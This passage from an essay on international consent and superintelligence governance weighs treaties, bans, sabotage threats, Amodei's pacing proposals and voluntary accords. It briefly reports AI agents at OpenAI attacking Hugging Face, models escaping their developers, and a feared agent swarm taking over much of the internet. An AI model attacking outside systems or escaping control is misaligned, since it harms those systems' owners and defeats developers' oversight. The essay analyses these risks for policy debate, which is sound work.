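Guzman argues that international law relies too much on consent. Requiring consent allows only changes that leave every affected state at least as well off, which rules out many that would do far more good than harm. If the ten owners in the earlier example were states, they could lawfully refuse a ban that would benefit the other ninety far more than it would harm the ten.

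The ninety could pay them, but Guzman thinks such bargains get harder as more states take part. The first world trade agreement, in the 1940s, was negotiated by 23 countries, which could form 253 pairs. When he wrote, the World Trade Organization (WTO) had 153 members, which could form 11,628 pairs, and a round of talks that began in 2001 had stalled. But his evidence also shows that states can achieve a lot by consent. Eight earlier rounds had cut average tariffs in industrialized countries from about 40% to under 4%.

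Supporters of a change can sometimes win consent by making it impossible for objectors to keep the status quo. After a UN conference failed to agree on fishing limits in 1958, Iceland claimed exclusive fishing rights up to 12 miles from its coast, later 50 miles and finally 200. Britain wanted to keep fishing there, but Iceland cut British lines and boarded ships, and it ignored a ruling against it by the International Court of Justice in 1974. Dozens of other countries made similar claims. By 1982 the opponents had little left to protect, and they accepted a 200-mile zone. Rich countries did something similar in the 1990s, when they replaced the old trade agreement with the WTO and made strict patent rules a condition of joining.

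Guzman acknowledges that this can feel like robbery at gunpoint. It also depends on who has the power to act. Iceland could keep others out of its waters, but a country can't keep others out of its share of the atmosphere. With a potentially catastrophic technology, the state that wants to go ahead is often the one that can change the status quo on its own.

Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, examined whether states were abandoning the requirement of consent in competition law, climate policy and the fight against terrorist financing. He found that formal international law had mostly kept the requirement, but that states were increasingly bypassing formal law through informal arrangements and unilateral action, which often placed some countries above others. In practice, the alternative to consent may therefore be rule by a few powerful states rather than majority rule.

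According to Pavel's summary, Besson (2016), in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*, defends consent because it gives small and weak states a way to resist domination by large ones. But Benvenisti and Downs (2014), in *Comment on Nico Krisch, "The Decay of Consent"*, think powerful states have turned consent into a formality that makes submission look legitimate. They quote a comparison of most states' consent to a computer user's acceptance of the terms of a new operating system.

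Pavel questions whether consent protects sovereignty. She draws on Immanuel Kant's argument about people who live without a government. Even if they all have a right to freedom, they disagree about where one person's freedom ends and another's begins, nobody has the authority to settle the matter, and nobody can be sure that others will show restraint. Their rights become secure only under common rules that none of them can opt out of. States are in the same position. Even a legally free government has little control over its citizens' future if it can't stop a neighbouring state from risking their lives.

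She proposes rewriting the Vienna Convention, the 1969 treaty about treaties, to include basic rights and duties for all states. But a new version would bind only the states that accepted it, so those with the most to lose could keep the old one.

Defenders also say that states are more likely to obey rules they have accepted. Guzman replies that states often break those rules too, and that a rule can do good even if many ignore it. Every major war involves war crimes, but banning them is worthwhile if it makes them rarer. This reply is weaker for a technology where one violation could cause a catastrophe. In the earlier example, ten countries each had a 90% chance of complying. An unenforced rule that halved each country's chance of going ahead would lower the risk that at least one did from 65% to 40%, which is an improvement but still far too dangerous.

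Guzman doesn't expect governments to accept a world parliament. He wants international organizations to issue more recommendations without waiting for every member's approval, and he wants states to face more pressure to follow them. He admits that reformers would find this too weak and that many governments would find it too strong, because nobody elects these organizations and correcting their mistakes would normally require unanimous consent.

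### A world authority

A world government could outlaw a technology and enforce the ban against everyone. In 2006 Bostrom introduced the broader term "singleton" for a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a democracy, a dictatorship, an AI, or a set of shared norms with effective enforcement. Any of these could end arms races and stop the state most optimistic about a technology from deciding for everyone.

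But a single authority would also block some good projects that at least one of many states would have tried. Columbus failed to persuade the king of Portugal to pay for his voyage and went to Spain instead. Under one European ruler, a single refusal might have been final. Being able to turn to another state is valuable when an experiment endangers only those who take part, but dangerous when it endangers everyone.

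The greater fear is that a world government could become a permanent tyranny. Past dictatorships have fallen because they lost wars, because their rulers died without a secure successor, or because people could see that others lived better abroad. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian world government would have no foreign rivals to defeat it and no better-off countries for its people to compare it with, and that new technology might solve its problem of succession. He guessed there was a 5% chance that such a government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Bostrom also counts permanent global tyranny as an existential risk.

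Nobody knows the true risks, but suppose separate states run a 0.3% risk of catastrophe each year, or about 26% over a century. If an authority lowered this to 0.1% a year but added a 0.1% annual risk of permanent tyranny, the chance of either disaster over the century would be about 18%. If it added a 0.3% annual risk of tyranny instead, the chance would be about 33% and, assuming the two outcomes are equally bad, the world would be better off without the authority.

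Founding an authority that could never be removed would be an irreversible choice, so the earlier arguments for waiting and for a high quota apply to it too, unless the danger from uncontrolled technology is growing so fast that waiting is worse. Its founders could give it a mandate that expires, but an authority strong enough to disarm a nuclear power might be strong enough to ignore the expiry date. States would also have to create it by consent, which objectors could refuse, or one state would have to impose it by force. If a rival might impose it, every great power would have a reason to race for the technology that made this possible.

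An authority with a single task would need less power than one with broad responsibilities, and would do less damage if it went wrong. The authority Bernard Baruch proposed in 1946 would have controlled uranium and dangerous atomic plants, and left governments to run everything else. This approach is feasible for a technology that depends on a few mines or factories. If people could build the technology from ordinary materials in any laboratory, even a single-task authority would have to watch almost everyone.

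## Who is deciding about superintelligent AI, and by what rule?

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) defines as AI vastly more capable than humans. People disagree about whether it would bring great benefits or end human control. Like the hundred decision-makers, each company can go ahead without asking anyone else.

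### Who can act now

The best-known developers are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, but China also has its own. The American and Chinese governments could each stop only the companies on their own territory. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

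No American law requires a company to get permission before it trains a more powerful model. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it lets them decide whether to build. In effect the quota is one company, so the company least worried about the danger can decide for everyone. A worried company may also go ahead for fear of falling behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this second problem, the one the race models capture.

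A company that holds back alone can't gain much time. If the leader stops for *d* months and its nearest rival is *L* months behind, the most advanced AI arrives later by *d* or *L* months, whichever is smaller, because the rival catches up after *L* months.

| Who stops | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|
| The leading company | a few months |
| All American companies | 6 to 12 months |
| All American and Chinese companies | as long as they all comply |

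Slowing down, like stopping, can delay the most advanced AI only by the length of the leader's lead. If American companies had a nine-month lead and worked at half speed, Chinese companies at full speed would catch up after 18 months. The most advanced AI would then be nine months behind where it would otherwise have been. This limit could be higher if followers depend on copying the leader, or if restrictions on chip sales slow China down.

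### A ban with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives two conditions for lifting the ban: scientists must broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support building it. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Bloomberg lists signatories ranging from Geoffrey Hinton to the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon.

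This is a double majority, like the one in the ozone treaty, with scientists as one electorate and the public as the other. It also reverses the status quo, since superintelligence would stay forbidden until both agreed. But the statement sets no numerical threshold for either group's agreement, and it doesn't specify which scientists and which public would count.

Suppose a broad consensus means that 80% of AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe below 1%, the break-even probability in the first example. In the AI Impacts survey, half the researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or a similar disaster, so the field is far from such a consensus. A panel drawn only from company staff might answer differently. Even a real consensus would be weak evidence if every scientist relied on the same few safety tests.

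Someone with legal authority would also have to impose the ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that goes further than the statement. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive regulations, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). To become law, the bill would need a majority in both houses, which in practice usually means 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. A permanent ban has less option value than the statement's conditional one, because if the technology later proved safe, its supporters would have to win a new vote to repeal the ban. The bill also could not bind Chinese companies in China.

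### A treaty, or a threat

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI, has drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Members would limit the scale of AI training and forbid research that brings superintelligence closer, but people could keep using today's AI. Because the two governments don't trust each other, the draft relies heavily on verification. It also forbids research that would make violations harder to detect, presumably including ways to train powerful models with less equipment.

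The United States and China would each have a veto over the treaty, since neither is likely to stop without the other. Once it was in force, the status quo would favour caution, because the halt would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risks. If that means no risk at all, the halt would never end. A treaty that named an acceptable level of risk would avoid this, but the governments would have to agree on that level. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

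Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could restrain one another without a treaty. If one state seemed close to gaining overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking data centres. The three expect this threat to deter every state from seeking such power. Any state capable of such sabotage could veto a project without anyone else's agreement.

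The threat could work even between governments that disagree about the risk of extinction, because each would still fear the other's dominance. But a government acting on what it knew about a rival's secret project might attack a harmless one or miss a dangerous one. It would also have no reason to attack a project it thought it could steal or copy in time. Wang now leads AI development at Meta. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

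### Asking for a brake

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier." Its main request is for the American government to back international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development (quoted in Willison 2026). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

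*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as a way to slow development if it ever becomes necessary. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which helps to explain why so many people could sign. Someone who puts the danger at 0.05% and someone who puts it at 15% can both want the ability to slow development, just as they could both accept a year's delay in the earlier example. The letter does not specify who would use the tools or how many would have to agree.

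A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) calls on all the leading companies to negotiate a common pace of development immediately, without waiting for governments, and to let outsiders verify it. Under that rule, only the companies would decide, and each could refuse the terms. Rivals who agree to limit what they produce may also break competition law, which protects the public from cartels.

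### Amodei's plan and the replies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has begun to speed up the building of better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which led Amodei to fear that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. Waiting has option value only if researchers can learn something in the meantime, and he thinks they now can.

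Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic only to the first. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but if American companies lead by at most a year, the first two steps would probably not gain that much time without the third.

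Leaders of rival companies welcomed Dario Amodei's call to slow frontier development, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, Elon Musk of xAI said that "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay points towards the right path. Only Altman made a specific commitment. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back abilities from the public would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test inside OpenAI.

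The governments whose help Amodei needed were less receptive. The newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins." It also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described the plan as an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the race down. Karpf's objection is about who decides, so it would still apply if Amodei were right about the risk.

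### A speed limit

Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed giving the decision to government. It outlined a five-part law for the leading companies, covering risk assessments, testing, evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and the overall pace of progress. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A qualified agency would set levels of ability that a model could not exceed without matching improvements in safety. The essay proposes no figures for these levels.

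The speed limit would bar a much more capable new model from helping to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. The agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. If each generation of AI has to wait before building the next, the length of the wait limits how many generations there can be in a year.

| Waiting period | Most generations in a year |
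|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

Training also takes time, so the real numbers would be lower. But the wait doesn't limit how much better each generation can be, and four large improvements in a year could be more than anyone can check. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told reporters that the proposed limits were "too fast" and would let companies get dangerously close to full self-improvement.

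When the wait ends, the company may go ahead unless the agency objects. An agency that is understaffed, unsure or under political pressure would let models through by doing nothing. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists can't reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so official approval might only make a dangerous one look safe. The group could instead require approval, as with new drugs, but unsure regulators might then block good models as well.

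The table compares these proposals with the present rule.

| Proposal | Who decides | Needed to go ahead | If nobody decides | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rule | each company | one willing company | development continues | none |
| October 2025 statement | scientists and the public | support from both | ban continues | not specified |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | member states | end of the catastrophic risks | halt continues | inspections and national laws |
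| Threat of sabotage | each state able to attack | no rival attacks | development continues | sabotage |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | left open | left open | development continues | tools not yet developed |
| Amodei's law | a government agency | a wait, and no objection | development continues after the wait | evaluators and legal penalties |

The ban and the halt in the table assume that someone has already put them in place. Until then, the first row applies.

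### What companies and governments have adopted

A company that pauses AI development alone can resume whenever it likes and can't make anyone else stop. Axios reported in July that Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training. In November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and held back new releases until it could detect misuse better. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay. Diario TI notes that he presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

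Anthropic has also begun to work with outside evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that companies are not giving evaluators the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. If he is right, the evaluators may miss the research that outsiders most need to check.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers more companies. Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* lists the four layers of checks each company promised: controls on its models, an internal team to test the controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of its board. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and several other companies attended but did not sign.

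The accord concerns how companies supervise their models and leaves them free to build whatever they choose. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass very different tests. It may still have some legal effect. In *What's In A Name?* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expects that such promises can shape what counts as reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. Someone harmed by a model might then find it easier to show that its developer was careless.

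Companies and officials met again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, as a result, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make it easier to notice if a company breaks its promise, but the White House announced no penalty for doing so.

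Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November. China publicly called dialogue with the United States an important pathway for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that the two sides are also setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. A warning could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but neither side has promised to stop anything.

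Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, and VOA reports that Trump said at a summit in the same city that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Even if an unwritten understanding counts as state consent, this one covers only military decisions and does not limit what companies may build.

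In 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular global dialogue on AI governance. The panel can give governments a shared account of the evidence, which would help if they ever had to judge whether a scientific consensus existed. But it can't tell them what to do, and the dialogue can't pass rules.

None of these pauses, accords and dialogues legally prohibits a company or state from building superintelligence. SB 53 is binding, but it mainly requires disclosure.

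### Has the public consented?

The Future of Life Institute released a poll of about 2,000 American adults with its 2025 statement. According to a forum thread by plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and 5% supported the current fast, unregulated development.

Whether 64% is enough for a ban depends on the default and the share of votes needed to change it. If superintelligence were forbidden unless a majority allowed it, it would stay forbidden, since at most 36% would vote to go ahead now. If it were allowed unless two thirds voted to forbid it, the ban would narrowly fail. The poll can therefore show what the public has decided only if there is already a rule for counting the answers.

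It is also weak evidence of how firmly people hold these views. A campaigning organization commissioned it, and few people would say that a powerful technology should go ahead before anyone has proved it safe. Respondents might be less opposed if the question mentioned the medical advances that a ban could delay or the possibility that China would continue, and more opposed if they heard more about the danger. A citizens' assembly would be a better test, because its members would hear both sides before they voted. Americans are also only about 4% of the people who would be exposed to a global catastrophe.

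The poll does undermine any claim that the public has agreed to the present course. Using today's chatbots doesn't mean accepting the risk of far more powerful AI, and people can't approve rules they haven't seen. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that in August the White House discussed oversight of the most advanced models with the large companies but kept its rulebook private, which annoyed smaller companies. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI itself says that choices about the most advanced AI belong to democratic processes.

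### The case against slowing down

People who oppose a slowdown may think the danger is small, as the typical superforecaster does. Amodei concedes that the 2026 Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, and *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* raises the possibility that ordinary negligence caused that year's hacks. If so, companies need better security more than a slower pace. But a company careless enough to let today's models escape might be careless with stronger ones too.

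Others think delay would do more harm than the risk. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. About 7 million people die worldwide every six weeks. If a six-week delay postponed advances that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, about 700,000 more people would die, or one person in 12,000. For people alive now, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by even 0.01 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.75 points. Like Bostrom's argument about timing, this calculation leaves out later generations.

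A third group fears the power that regulators would gain. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the video company Argil, complains that Amodei discusses at length how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker reports that he also expects the largest companies to write the rules and keep out competitors. Amodei would apply his law only to the leading companies, which answers part of the complaint. But Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. This supports Le Pogam's fear of the largest companies, although Bullock wants stronger regulation. Leaving the companies alone would not keep power dispersed either, because a superintelligence would give great power to whoever controlled it.

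The fear of a rival's lead is harder to answer. Suppose the American government thinks the risk of catastrophe is 5% if its own companies finish first and 15% if Chinese companies do. If China is certain to continue, an American halt raises the risk from 5% to 15% by that estimate. But the Chinese government may believe the same with the countries reversed. Both would then race because each thought it was making the world safer. Like the duellists, they would choose the same act for contradictory reasons, and they can't both be right. If both stopped, they would avoid the risk whichever government was right.

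The argument about rivals therefore counts much more against stopping alone than against stopping together under an agreement that both sides can verify. In his second essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei also opposes a pause because he expects AI to bring great benefits and believes companies can build it safely. If those reasons are enough for him to reject even a joint pause, a verified agreement with China would not change his mind, but evidence that the technology can't be made safe should, since he says Anthropic would then stop.
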